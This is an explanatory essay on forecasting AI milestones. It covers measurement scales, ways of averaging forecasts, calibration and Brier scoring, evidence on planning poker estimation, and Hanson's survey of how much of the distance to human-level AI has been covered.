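# Estimating how far away AI capability milestones are: scales, aggregation and calibration

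## What it means to say how far away a milestone is

People who plan AI research, regulate it or invest in it often ask how long it will be before AI systems can do a particular thing. An answer needs a milestone, which is a capability whose arrival someone can in principle check (such as a score on a benchmark test or a proof of a named theorem), and a statement of how far away it is. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed a database of 257 predictions reaching back to 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline for machines with human-comparable abilities. Some forecasters had named a year, others had given a range, and a few had given a year with a 50% likelihood attached. Armstrong had to reduce each answer to a single date to make them comparable. The form of an answer therefore limits how people can combine it with other answers and how they can check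 it later.

### One belief in five forms

Take an invented case. In 2026 a forecaster considers a household robot that can clean a kitchen it has never seen, without help, in nine attempts out of ten. She expects it in 2030. She could express that belief in any of these ways:

| Form | Her statement | What it takes to get a date from it |
|---|---|---|
| Date | "In 2030" | Nothing more |
| Time band | "Two to six years from now" | A rule for choosing a point inside the band |
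| Share of the distance | "Two-thirds of the way there" | A starting point (here 2018) and a steady pace |
| Multiple of a finished task | "Twice the work of cleaning a familiar kitchen" | The time the finished task took (here two years), and the same pace again |
| Orders of magnitude of a proxy | "A hundred times more training computation" | A growth rate (here tenfold every two years), and the belief that computation is what the robot lacks |

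An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the last statement puts the robot two orders of magnitude away. Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations used to build the system. People use it as a proxy because they can count it, unlike "progress in robotics".

All five statements put the milestone four years away only because the assumptions in the right-hand column agree. If growth in computation slowed to tenfold every four years, the last statement would give 2034 while the first would still give 2030, and the forecaster would have to decide which of the two she believed. The lower three rows describe work or resources, which have to be divided by a pace to give a time.

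### What arithmetic each scale allows

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by which changes to the numbers preserve what they represent. The weakest of its four scales uses numbers only as labels, like those on football shirts, and is the only one with no bearing on distance.

An ordinal scale ranks things without fixing the size of the steps between them. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. Coded time bands in a survey are also ordinal. Suppose the options "under 5 years", "5 to 20 years" and "over 20 years" are coded 1, 2 and 3. Three engineers all choose the middle band, while two economists choose the shortest and a third chooses the longest. The engineers' mean code is 2 and the economists' is 1.67, so the engineers seem to expect a longer wait. But the codes 1, 2 and 10 preserve the order equally well, and they raise the economists'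 mean to 4, which reverses the comparison. The median, or middle answer when the answers are ranked, is the middle band for the engineers and the shortest for the economists under either coding. Banded answers can therefore be summarised by a median but not by a mean. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) attributes the general principle to Stevens, which is to use only statistics that remain valid when one legitimate set of numbers is replaced by another.

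Analysts often avoid the restriction by replacing each band with its midpoint in years. Armstrong did this with the ranges in his database, rounding down. Stevens thought the step "not strictly proper" for ordinal data, because it assumes that the scale is even within the band. With bands of years the unit is known, and the doubtful assumption is that the answers are spread evenly around the midpoint. That assumption does little harm in a band from 5 to 7 years, but it matters a good deal in a band from 10 to 100, where the arithmetic midpoint is 55 and the geometric midpoint is about 32. An open-ended band such as "over 20 years" has no midpoint.

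An interval scale, such as calendar dates, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. The gap between 2026 and 2030 equals the gap between 2030 and 2034, so a mean date makes sense, but it makes no sense to call one date twice another. Periods of time lie on a ratio scale, which has a true zero, so eight years is twice as long as four. Stevens held that one may take logarithms only on a ratio scale. A later version of his table, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, assigns the median to ordinal scales, the arithmetic mean to interval scales and the geometric mean to ratio scales.

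Not every statistician accepts these rules. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who apply the scheme ignore old criticisms of it and decades of work in data analysis. Although Stevens's table rules out means for ordinal data, he conceded that they often give useful results, and warned only that they go wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. The steps in AI forecasts are frequently very unequal, so his warning deserves some weight here even if the prohibition does not.

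### Remaining time on a logarithmic scale

Forecasters often put the time remaining until a milestone on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps are equal ratios, so 1 to 10 years is as far as 10 to 100. Remaining time suits this scale because it cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit. An estimate of "10 years, give or take 20" includes dates in the past. Stating the uncertainty as a ratio avoids this, since "10 years, to within a factor of three" means anything from 3.3 to 30 years. Those two limits are equally far from 10 on a logarithmic scale.

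Errors in such estimates also tend to multiply together, because the time left is the work left divided by the pace of work, and a forecaster can misjudge both. In the kitchen robot example, the forecaster estimated four years. If there is twice as much work as she thought and it goes half as fast, the robot takes 16 years. If there is half as much work and it goes twice as fast, it takes one year. Both outcomes differ from her estimate by a factor of four, but the late one is 12 years off and the early one only 3. Errors that are equal as ratios therefore produce a long right tail when measured in years.

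The logarithmic scale also has drawbacks. It gives the gap between one month and ten months as much space as the gap between ten years and a hundred, which may be the wrong emphasis for someone planning a power station. It also cannot represent the answer "never".

### Combining 2, 10 and 100 years

Aggregation means combining several people's forecasts into one. Suppose three people say that a milestone is 2, 10 and 100 years away. The arithmetic mean is 112/3, or 37.3 years. The geometric mean is the cube root of 2 × 10 × 100, or 12.6 years. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the same number. The median is 10 years. The first row below shows these results, and the other two show what happens when one person gives a more extreme answer.

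| Answers in years | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 10, 100 | 37.3 | 12.6 | 10 |
| 2, 10, 1,000 | 337.3 | 27.1 | 10 |
| 0.2, 10, 100 | 36.7 | 5.8 | 10 |

In an arithmetic mean, a difference of one year counts the same whether the estimates are short or long. The longest estimate therefore dominates, and changing an estimate from two years to ten weeks hardly affects the result. This is appropriate if, for example, a cost accrues every year until the milestone arrives and the aim is to estimate the total. The geometric mean is appropriate if errors are best measured as ratios, so that an estimate ten times too long is as bad as one ten times too short. The median depends only on the order of the answers. If one of three answers is "never", the median is still finite, unlike either mean, but it ignores how far the other answers are from the middle one, which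 may discard useful information.

The geometric mean is meaningful only for periods. Counted from 2026, the three answers of 2, 10 and 100 years give the dates 2028, 2036 and 2126. The geometric mean of those year numbers is about 2063, almost the same as their arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of the periods is about 12.6 years, which gives a date around the middle of 2038. The two results differ only because the calendar counts years from an arbitrary zero instead of from 2026.

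None of these methods removes an error that all three people share. If all their estimates are three times too long, every average of them will be too. The same choices arise, with complications, when people give whole probability curves instead of single numbers.

### Calibration, sharpness and scoring

Probabilistic forecasts allow a different kind of check. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, call a forecasting method calibrated if events it gives probability *p* happen with relative frequency *p*. Of the milestones a forecaster gives a 20% chance of arriving by a set date, one in five should do so. For forecasts of dates, the check uses quantiles. A forecaster's 10% quantile for a milestone is the date before which she thinks it has a 10% chance of arriving. Over many milestones, about a tenth should arrive before their 10% quantiles.

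Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. A forecaster who puts every milestone somewhere between next year and 2150 may turn out to be calibrated, but the forecasts are too wide to help anybody. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, showed how calibrated forecasts can differ with a simulation of 10,000 forecasts. They drew each outcome from a bell curve whose centre changed every time. One simulated forecaster knew the centre, while another ignored it and issued the same wide curve every time. Both passed the standard test of calibration, but a range meant to catch 80% of outcomes was about 2.6 units wide for the informed forecaster and about 3.6 for the other. The narrowness of a forecast is called its sharpness. It depends on the forecast alone, whereas calibration depends on forecasts and outcomes together. Gneiting and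 colleagues recommend aiming for the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated.

A scoring rule rewards both qualities in one number. The best known comes from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. For each possible outcome, take the probability that the forecaster gave it, subtract 1 if it happened or 0 if it did not, and square the difference. Add these squares up, then average over all the forecasts:

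P = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

Here *f* is the forecast probability, *E* is the 1 or 0, *i* runs over the *n* forecasts and *j* over the possible outcomes. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. (Many later users count only the event itself and leave out its absence, which halves every score for yes-or-no questions.)

Suppose a forecaster gives the kitchen robot an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. Lower scores are better under this rule. If the robot arrives, she scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If it does not, she scores 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. If she really believes 80%, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.32. Stating either 100% or 60% would raise it to 0.40, so she has no reason to state anything except what she believes.

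Brier's example was a set of ten rain forecasts, for occasions on which it rained three times. The forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who had said 30% every time would have been exactly calibrated and would have scored 0.42. Brier also compared probabilities with results for 85 forecasts, and found that it rained only half the time when forecasters had put the chance at 80% or more. Forecasters can use such a comparison to correct themselves, and Brier's colleagues could compile one quickly because they forecast rain over six-hour periods.

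### Why distant milestones say little about calibration

Nobody can fill such a table for milestones decades away. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that no one has a track record of predicting artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level, because by their definition it has not arrived. Their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models drafted and researchers checked, adds that a good record on short, well-specified questions does not necessarily carry over to long and vague ones. The existing record is lopsided because, until the machine exists, a predicted date can only be proved wrong. Armstrong and Sotala found 15 predictions that had already failed.

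Calibration would be hard to judge from a small number of milestones even if the questions were clean. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten unrelated milestones a 10% chance of arriving by a certain year, and one of them does. The forecaster looks well calibrated, but if the true chance had been 30% each, there would still have been about a 15% chance of one or none arriving.

Milestones are also related, because a single unexpected advance in training methods can bring many of them forward together. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021, in which experienced forecasters underestimated progress on two benchmarks, one of competition mathematics and one of general knowledge. Forecasters underestimated progress again in his follow-up contest for 2023. If *n* errors have a correlation of *r* with one another, they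 carry as much information about the forecaster's average bias as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent errors, so twenty errors with a correlation of 0.5 carry about as much as two independent ones.

Forecasters also consult overlapping evidence. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the data behind such forecasts, found that repeated observations depend heavily on a small number of sources. Sarma and colleagues suspect that social ties also make forecasts less independent, since forecasters and AI laboratories share networks and incentives.

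People can score part of a forecast before its final date. If a forecast gives a milestone a 30% chance by 2026 and 80% by 2040, they can score the 2026 part now. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked a panel of experts what the field should study, and the panel put validating partly unresolved forecasts among the highest priorities. Such validation helps most where early results are a guide to later ones, which depends on what kind of work remains.

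### Routine work and breakthroughs

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which is progress through a lot of hard work and money, from "insight", which is progress that requires an idea nobody has had yet. People forecast grind fairly well, because the steps are known, similar projects have been finished before, and estimators soon learn how wrong they were. Managers can often judge how long a project will take, at least when they aren't working on it themselves, and even release dates for video games, which involve plenty of creative work, tend to be optimistic but not absurd. Breakthroughs lack these advantages. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with the prime numbers, even though the statement to be proved is clear. If AI requires new insights, nobody can even list them, so there is no agreed total against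 which to measure "two-thirds of the way", and the error bars should be much wider. Armstrong and Sotala would accept a forecast based on grind only from someone who has made a good case that the milestone requires nothing else, and they often found that case missing from arguments that AI will arrive once computers reach a certain power.

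## Planning poker: sizing routine software work by comparison

Much of the work in a software project is grind in Armstrong and Sotala's sense. Developers adding a search box or a payment form to a program with dozens of similar features can usually list the steps before they start, but they still find it hard to say how many hours each feature will take. Planning poker is a popular way of estimating such work. A team compares each new task with one it has finished and gives it a size in story points, units of relative effort with no fixed length in hours. The team later works out a date from the number of points it completes in a few weeks.

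### How a round works

The tasks are usually "user stories", short descriptions of something a user should be able to do. Suppose a team has already built a page where customers change their address, and has given it 3 points. It now has to size a page where customers cancel an order. Poženel, Fürst and colleagues (2023), in *Agile Effort Estimation*, and Coding Horror's *Let's Play Planning Poker!* describe much the same steps:

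1. Each developer takes a deck of cards, typically with the values 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 20, 40 and 100.
2. The product owner, who decides what the software should do, presents the story and answers questions. The developers discuss the work without mentioning numbers.
3. Each developer privately compares the story with the reference task and lays a card face down.
4. Everyone turns over their cards at the same moment.
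5. If the cards differ widely, the people who played the lowest and the highest explain why.
6. The developers choose again, and repeat the round until they agree.

Say the first cards are 3, 5, 5 and 13. The developer who played 13 points out that the shop must also refund the payment, a step the others had forgotten. In the second round the team plays 8, 8, 8 and 13, and after a short discussion it settles on 8.

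Team members choose their cards privately to guard against anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first number they hear. Tamrakar and Jørgensen, in *Does the Use of Fibonacci Numbers in Planning Poker Affect Effort Estimates?*, give the example of a senior developer or project manager who influences everyone else by naming a figure early. Teams combine their estimates mostly through discussion, but Tamrakar and Jørgensen add that a team may take the mean or median of the last cards if it cannot agree.

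### Descent from Delphi

Planning poker descends from Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed to collect expert forecasts. The experts do not meet. An organiser sends them all the same questions, collects their answers, and returns an anonymous summary with the reasons people gave. The experts then revise their answers, and the organiser repeats this for a few rounds. ACCU's *Delphi and group estimation* (2021) mentions a 1970 forecast of the state of computing in 2000 as one early use. Also in 1970, Farquhar became the first to apply Delphi to software estimation. The software engineer Barry Boehm then had the experts meet in one room, a version called Wideband Delphi. The Agile Alliance, an association of software practitioners, dates Boehm's proposal to the 1970s and the current form of planning poker to a 2002 article by James Grenning. Mike Cohn's book *Agile Estimating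 and Planning* made planning poker popular from 2005.

Each step made the procedure quicker and gave up some anonymity. *Know when to hold ‘em, know when to fold ‘em* (Haugen and Moløkken-Østvold, 2006) classes Delphi as heavily structured and anonymous, with no interaction and major overhead, and planning poker as light, open and interactive. Because participants reveal their estimates simultaneously, planning poker keeps a little of Delphi's independence, at least in the first round. Sackman, a critic of Delphi quoted by ACCU, noted that much of its popularity rested on the claim that groups judge better than individuals. Researchers can test that claim for planning poker because the tasks finish within weeks.

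### Why the gaps between cards widen

Grenning's first deck contained only 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10 and "infinity", which meant that a task was too large to estimate. He wanted to save time and saw no point in estimating more precisely than anyone yet needed. Later decks followed the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Cohn justifies this spacing in Mountain Goat Software's *Why the Fibonacci Sequence Works Well for Estimating* by citing Weber's law, which says that the smallest difference people can notice grows in proportion to the size of what they are comparing. Most people can tell a one-kilogram weight from a two-kilogram one by hand, but not 20 kilograms from 21. After 2, each Fibonacci number is roughly 60% larger than the last, so the cards are spaced almost evenly on a logarithmic scale.

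Cohn's teams replaced 21 with 20 because stakeholders read too much precision into 21, and then added 40 and 100 after experimenting. They also tried plain doubling (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32), which worked equally well. Tamrakar and Jørgensen checked the spacing against the typical accuracy of software estimates, which they put at about ±30%. With that margin, a 5 covers 3.5 to 6.5 and an 8 covers 5.6 to 10.4, so neighbouring cards overlap slightly and leave few gaps.

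### From points to weeks

Suppose the remaining stories add up to 120 points and the team has been completing 24 points in every two-week period. Its velocity is then 24 points per period, and the remaining work should take five periods, or ten weeks. Mountain Goat Software's *Agile Estimating Planning* (2010) illustrates the idea with garden work. If a pile looks like 80 wheelbarrow loads and the gardener moves 20 in the first hour, the whole job should take four hours.

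Points alone don't give a date. If the team had called its reference task 30 instead of 3, the backlog would be 1,200 points and the velocity 240, and the forecast would still be ten weeks. The team could even underestimate every story by half without changing the forecast, because the same error would affect both the backlog and the velocity and cancel out. But an error in velocity alone changes the date. If the team completed 18, 24 and 30 points in the last three periods, its average is 24, but the backlog would take more than 13 weeks at 18 points per period and eight weeks at 30. A new team with no record has to guess its velocity, so estimating in points doesn't help it forecast the date.

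The division also assumes that the points lie on a ratio scale, which the game itself does not require. An 8-point story has to take about four times as long as a 2-point story. If developers can only rank stories correctly, the points are ordinal and their total means little. The remaining stories must also resemble the finished ones, because a team that does the well-understood work first will measure a velocity that is too high for the rest.

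### Against individual estimates and open discussion

Haugen and Moløkken-Østvold studied a British team of 8 to 12 developers over four releases. The team estimated by open discussion for the first two releases and by planning poker for the last two. The median task took exactly as long as estimated under both methods. The mean relative error (actual minus estimated effort, divided by actual effort) was −0.08 with open discussion and −0.26 with planning poker, so the team overestimated some tasks more after the change. The team also had two more releases of experience by then, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

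Their second study had a better control. Over four two-week periods, a Norwegian team of four to six people used planning poker to estimate half of its tasks, while individual experts estimated the other half. The team estimated in hours and without a fixed deck, so the study tested the reveal and the discussion. Moløkken-Østvold and Haugen (2007), in *Combining Estimates With Planning Poker*, report that the group's consensus was less optimistic and more accurate than a mechanical combination of the members' own estimates for the same tasks. However, the individual experts did about as well on their half. The median task was again exactly on target in both halves, but some planning-poker tasks overran substantially.

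One possible reason is that the discussion changed the work. According to Chuniversiteit's *Using planning poker for combining expert estimates in software projects*, a summary of the later journal article, developers spent twice as long on the median planning-poker task as on the median control task. The random allocation may have given planning poker the harder tasks. But groups also identify subtasks that individuals overlook, and the developers deleted about twice as many control statements in the planning-poker tasks, which suggests they spent time simplifying the code.

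Experience seems to matter more than planning poker itself. In *On using planning poker for estimating user stories*, Mahnič and Hovelja (2012) had 13 student teams build the same records system from the same user stories, and analysed the estimates of ten teams. They compared each team's consensus with the average of its members' first-round estimates. The students' first-round estimates were already too optimistic, and planning poker made them more so. Experts who estimated the same stories as a group came much closer to the actual effort, and their consensus tended to be more accurate than the average of their individual estimates.

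Poženel and colleagues compared planning poker with two quicker methods, the bucket system and affinity estimation, in which developers individually place most of the stories on a size scale and then discuss the ones they disagree about. Eight student teams (29 students in all) built the same web application over four three-week periods and estimated every story by all three methods in varying order. The researchers measured error by dividing the difference between actual and estimated effort by the smaller of the two. The median error was 0.71 for planning poker, so the typical estimate was too high or too low by a factor of about 1.7. The bucket system had the same median, and affinity estimation was slightly less accurate. Planning poker sessions took 27 minutes on average, and sessions with the other methods took about 16. The students didn't improve steadily with practice, as their median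 error with planning poker was 0.66 in the first period and 0.85 in the last.

### How the scale and the reference task shift the answer

Tamrakar and Jørgensen asked 104 computer science students to estimate how many hours they would need to build a small registration website. Half chose from the whole numbers up to 40, and half from 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 20, 30 and 40. The researchers excluded students who rated their own skill as poor, which left 89. The median estimate was 20 hours on the linear scale and 8 hours on the Fibonacci scale. Those are the middle values of the two scales, and Tamrakar and Jørgensen suggest that uncertain people tend towards the middle of whatever scale they are given.

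The effect was smaller among professionals. Sixteen employees of a Nepalese software company formed four teams and estimated ten requirements, half with each type of deck. The median was 6.75 hours with linear cards and 5 hours with Fibonacci cards. This difference narrowly missed conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07), although a comparison by rank was significant. Teams with above-average skill for a requirement gave a median of 5.5 hours with either deck, while less skilled teams gave 8 hours with linear cards and 4.75 with Fibonacci cards. Nobody built the software, so the experiment does not show which deck was more accurate. For a team that works in points, dividing by velocity would cancel a shift that changed every estimate by the same percentage, but not one that shrank estimates most for the stories the team understands least.

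The choice of reference task matters as well. In *Relative Estimation of Software Development Effort*, Jørgensen ran four experiments with developers and managers from Ukraine, Vietnam and Thailand. In each, he randomly split the participants into groups and reversed the direction of the comparison between them. The table gives the median answers.

| What they compared | Participants | With one task as reference | With the other as reference |
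|---|---|---|---|
| A large system, A, and a small one, B, in hours | 69 | B takes 40 hours less than A | A takes 80 hours more than B |
| Two similar systems, C and D, estimated in turn | 35 | D takes 66 hours more than C | C takes 70 hours more than D |
| C and D, as percentages | 34 | D takes 78% of C's hours | C takes 70% of D's hours |
| Two user stories; the reference has 10 points | 62 | The larger story has 23 points | The smaller story has 3 points |

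The real difference in the first row was at least 180 hours, so both groups judged the systems to be far more similar than they were. The group that used the large system as its reference also estimated that system at only 64 hours. The other group estimated 150 hours, and the real figure was more than 200. Jørgensen explains this with the psychologist Amos Tversky's theory that people comparing two things tend to neglect features that only the reference has, and a large system has many such features. In the third row, both groups showed a different bias and judged the system they were estimating to be the smaller one. Jørgensen suspects that a question about percentages leads people to expect an answer below 100.

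The last row is the most relevant to planning poker. Developers who started from the small story estimated that the large one was 2.3 times its size, while those who started from the large story put the ratio at 3.3. The actual ratio was at least 3. If a team measured its velocity on small stories and then faced a backlog of large ones, a compression from 3.3 to 2.3 would make its forecast about 30% too short. Jørgensen therefore advises against small reference stories. In a repeat of the first experiment with 45 students, a prize for accuracy did not remove the bias. He expects familiarity with both tasks to weaken it, though. When he asked Ukrainian developers to compare the populations of Ukraine and Russia, which they knew well, the direction of the comparison made no difference.

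### Whether points track effort

Jørgensen and Escott (2022), in *Relative estimates of software development effort*, tested a common argument for story points, that people compare more easily than they measure. They randomly assigned 102 professional developers to estimate the same tasks in story points or in hours. The estimates in points were less accurate and took longer, even among developers with long experience of points. In a second experiment, 20 developers completed the same five programming tasks. The relative effort the tasks required differed a good deal from one developer to another, so a team's points depend partly on who will do the work.

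Project records give a similarly weak result. In *On the Relationship Between Story Points and Development Effort*, Tawosi, Moussa and Sarro (2022) examined 37,440 user stories from 37 open-source projects. The correlation between points and development time was strong in only 7% of the projects, medium in 58% and low in 35%. In 78% of cases, the points developers gave were also out of proportion to the time taken. For many stories the researchers had to approximate development time, which would weaken any correlation, but they got similar results where the actual time was available.

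Estimates in hours are not very precise either. Shape of Code's *Software task estimation using LLMs is fake research* (2026) puts a third of developers' estimates for tasks of a few hours exactly on target, two-thirds within a factor of two and 95% within a factor of four. The same blog describes a rare dataset from a team of three who estimated in story points and recorded their hours. Their accuracy followed nearly the same pattern, except that when they erred consistently, they always underestimated.

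A forecast for a whole backlog can be more accurate than the estimates for its individual stories, because some of the errors cancel. Suppose the 120 points consist of 30 stories of equal size, each with a typical error of 60%. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the total is 60% divided by the square root of 30, or about 11%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, perhaps because many of the stories depend on the same unfamiliar payment system, the total's typical error is about 29%. All the studies above scored single tasks, so they don't measure how often whole-backlog forecasts like the ten-week one come true.

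### Four conditions, and what they would mean for a breakthrough

A team that wants a date from planning poker needs finished tasks comparable to the one it is estimating. Those tasks give the points their meaning, and Jørgensen's experiments show how far estimates drift when the comparison is poor. A breakthrough has no comparable finished task. Suppose the household robot's developers have finished 96 points of routine work on cameras, motors and software. The remaining item is to make the robot cope with kitchens it has never seen, which nobody knows how to do. They could call this 24 points, and at a velocity of 24 it would be done in two weeks. But they measured that velocity on routine work, so they can't use it to convert these 24 points into time.

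Feedback also has to arrive quickly. A team that is wrong about its pace finds out after two weeks and can correct the next forecast. AcaWiki's *What we do and don't know about software development effort estimation* lists Jørgensen's recommendations, which include using past estimation errors to set the minimum and maximum of a new estimate. Forecasters of distant breakthroughs have no such record of past errors.

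Velocity must be fairly stable too, which in practice means similar people doing similar work with similar tools. It can change even in ordinary software work. Language models may shorten some programming tasks, and Shape of Code predicts that developers will respond by putting more functionality into each task. A velocity measured before that change would then no longer apply. Research on an unsolved problem may produce nothing usable for years and then succeed in a week. The average number of points completed so far is little help in predicting when that week will come, so estimating waiting times for breakthroughs requires other methods.

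Finally, the team needs to know what steps will complete the work. When a story is too large to size, developers split it into smaller ones that they can compare with past work. For a breakthrough, they could list the experiments they plan to run and perhaps estimate those quite well, but completing them would not guarantee a result. Grenning's original deck had an "infinity" card for a task that nobody could size, and a backlog that contains such a task has no finite total to divide by the team's velocity.

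## Hanson's question: what share of the distance has been covered

A research field has no backlog of sized tasks, so its members cannot calculate a velocity in story points, but they can look back over a long period and judge how far they have come. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, did this in 2012 after attending a conference of probability specialists in AI. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he asked how far the field had come in twenty years, compared with how far it still had to go to reach human-level abilities. For the areas he knew best, he guessed 5–10% of the distance, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others at the conference who had been in the field for twenty years roughly agreed. If that was typical, Hanson concluded, human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and "maybe a great many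 centuries".

### From a share to a number of years

Suppose a researcher has worked in a subfield for *t* years, and in that time it has covered a share *f* of the distance between where she found it and human level. Its average pace is *f*/*t* per year and a share of 1 − *f* remains, so at the same pace

remaining time = t(1 − f)/f

If the household robot is two-thirds of the way after eight years, the remaining third would take 8 × (1/3) ÷ (2/3), or four more years, at the same rate. An answer of 10% in 20 years gives 180 more years, and 5% in 20 years gives 380.

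When the share is small, a slight change in it greatly alters the forecast. Moving from 5% to 10% shortens the forecast by 200 years, while moving from 50% to 55% shortens it by less than four. Averaging the answers before converting them to years also gives a different result from averaging them afterwards. Shares of 1% and 19% average 10%, which implies 180 years, but converted separately they give 1,980 and 85 years, which average more than 1,000. The median largely avoids this problem because the formula reverses the order of the answers, which leaves the middle one in the middle.

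Until 2017, Hanson kept asking researchers he met at conferences and workshops. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists their replies in *Hanson AI Expert Survey*. The table shows some of these replies and the wait each implies.

| Respondent | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left at a constant pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None noticed | 380 |
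| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | None noticed | 180 |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | No answer | 80 |
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | No answer | 0 |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| Francesca Rossi, 2015 | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | Faster in the last five years | 180 |
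| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | No answer | Over 3,980 |

Hanson wanted people to judge each field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier. He hoped this would keep them from defining the field, in hindsight, around whatever had advanced.

### Why a second survey gave a tenth of the time

A larger group answered a similar question in 2016. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 authors from two machine-learning conferences and received 352 replies, mostly to questions about dates and probabilities. Some respondents also considered three levels of progress in their own area: the level when they started, the current level, and the level needed for software to have roughly human-level ability at the area's tasks. They estimated what fraction of the distance from the first level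 to the third their area had covered. The period was therefore each person's career, whereas Hanson had fixed it at twenty years.

In *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, AI Impacts converted the answers from both groups into years remaining from 2020. For example, a 5% answer given in 2012 implies 380 more years from that date, or 372 from 2020, which is also the median for Hanson's group.

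| Respondents | Number | Median years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's informal survey | About 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, all usable answers | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| Under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| 20 years or more | 8 | 142 | 2162 |

AI Impacts excluded the four of its 111 answers from 2016 that were 100% or more, because it wanted to know how long the unfinished subfields would take. But to find when the median subfield reaches human level, a finished subfield should count as a wait of zero. Restoring the four answers would hardly move the median, but the choice could matter more in a group as small as Hanson's, where both Faltings and Kautz put constraint satisfaction past human level.

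Hanson suggested the experience filter in an email to AI Impacts in February 2020. It roughly quadruples the 2016 median and leaves the two surveys a factor of 2.6 apart, although the filtered figure is based on eight people. Part of the remaining gap may come from the choice of fields. Hanson had asked about analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which nobody in the 2016 sample named.

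AI Impacts offers two explanations for the effect of experience. Most of the progress may have been recent, so that longer careers include more of the slow years, or newcomers may overestimate the progress they have seen. A simpler explanation could be that people tend to give a similar percentage however long they have been watching, in which case the formula produces longer forecasts for those with longer careers. A researcher with five years in the field would match the median of the least experienced group by answering about 15%, and one with 20 years would match the median of the most experienced group by answering about 12%, though medians allow only a rough reconstruction. Grace and colleagues also found that seniority did not predict the dates researchers gave when asked directly, which would be odd if experience had taught them that AI was much further off.

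### How much acceleration changes the answer

In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and 10% said the first half. Of Hanson's respondents, four saw acceleration, three saw a steady pace, two saw a slowdown and six gave no answer. All four reports of acceleration date from 2014 or later.

Acceleration can shorten the forecast enormously. Take a field that covers 10% of the distance in 20 years while its rate of progress doubles every five. If it covers one unit in the first five years, it covers 2, 4 and 8 in the next three periods, which makes 15 units. Those 15 units are 10% of the distance, so the whole is 150. The following three periods add 16, 32 and 64 units and bring the total to 127, and at the pace the field has then reached, the last 23 take little more than a year. The field arrives after about 16 more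 years instead of 180. For any doubling time *d*,

remaining time = d × log₂[1 + (2^(t/d) − 1)/f] − t

| Rate of progress, before and after the answer | Years left after covering 10% in 20 years |
|---|---|
| Halves every 20 years | Never arrives |
| Constant | 180 |
| Doubles every 20 years | 49 |
| Doubles every 10 years | 30 |
| Doubles every 5 years | 16 |

If the rate halves every 20 years, progress levels off at 20% of the distance. In the last three rows, the field covers 1.4, 2 and 4 times as much of the distance in the second decade as in the first. A respondent who says only that progress was faster in the second half could mean any of these three cases, so the 67% figure shows that the constant-pace forecasts are probably too long, but not by how much.

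### What the percentages measure

The share of a distance covered is meaningful only if the distance can be measured in equal units, and nobody has defined such a unit for progress in AI. The demonstration that impressed Hanson most in 2012 was a program that wrote sentences describing short videos. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences as true and 7.9% as describing a salient event. If researchers had taken 20 years to reach those scores from zero, and a perfect score counted as human level, the formula would give 55 more years on the first measure and 233 on the second.

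Even for a single measure, the share of the distance covered depends on the scale. Suppose a speech recogniser's error rate falls from 40% to 10%, while the human error rate is 5%. The recogniser has covered 86% of the distance to human performance in percentage points, but only 67% in halvings of the error rate. The remaining errors may also be the hardest to remove, in which case both figures overstate the progress made.

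The end point can also move. According to *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, people discover more of what "human-level AI" involves as AI systems pass more tests, so the goal seems further away. A field that had covered 10 units of a supposed 100 might later have covered 30 of a supposed 400. Its researchers would then lower their estimate from 10% to 7.5%, even though they had achieved three times as much. Hanson's rule about old definitions keeps the definition of the field constant, but respondents can still change their minds about what a human can do.

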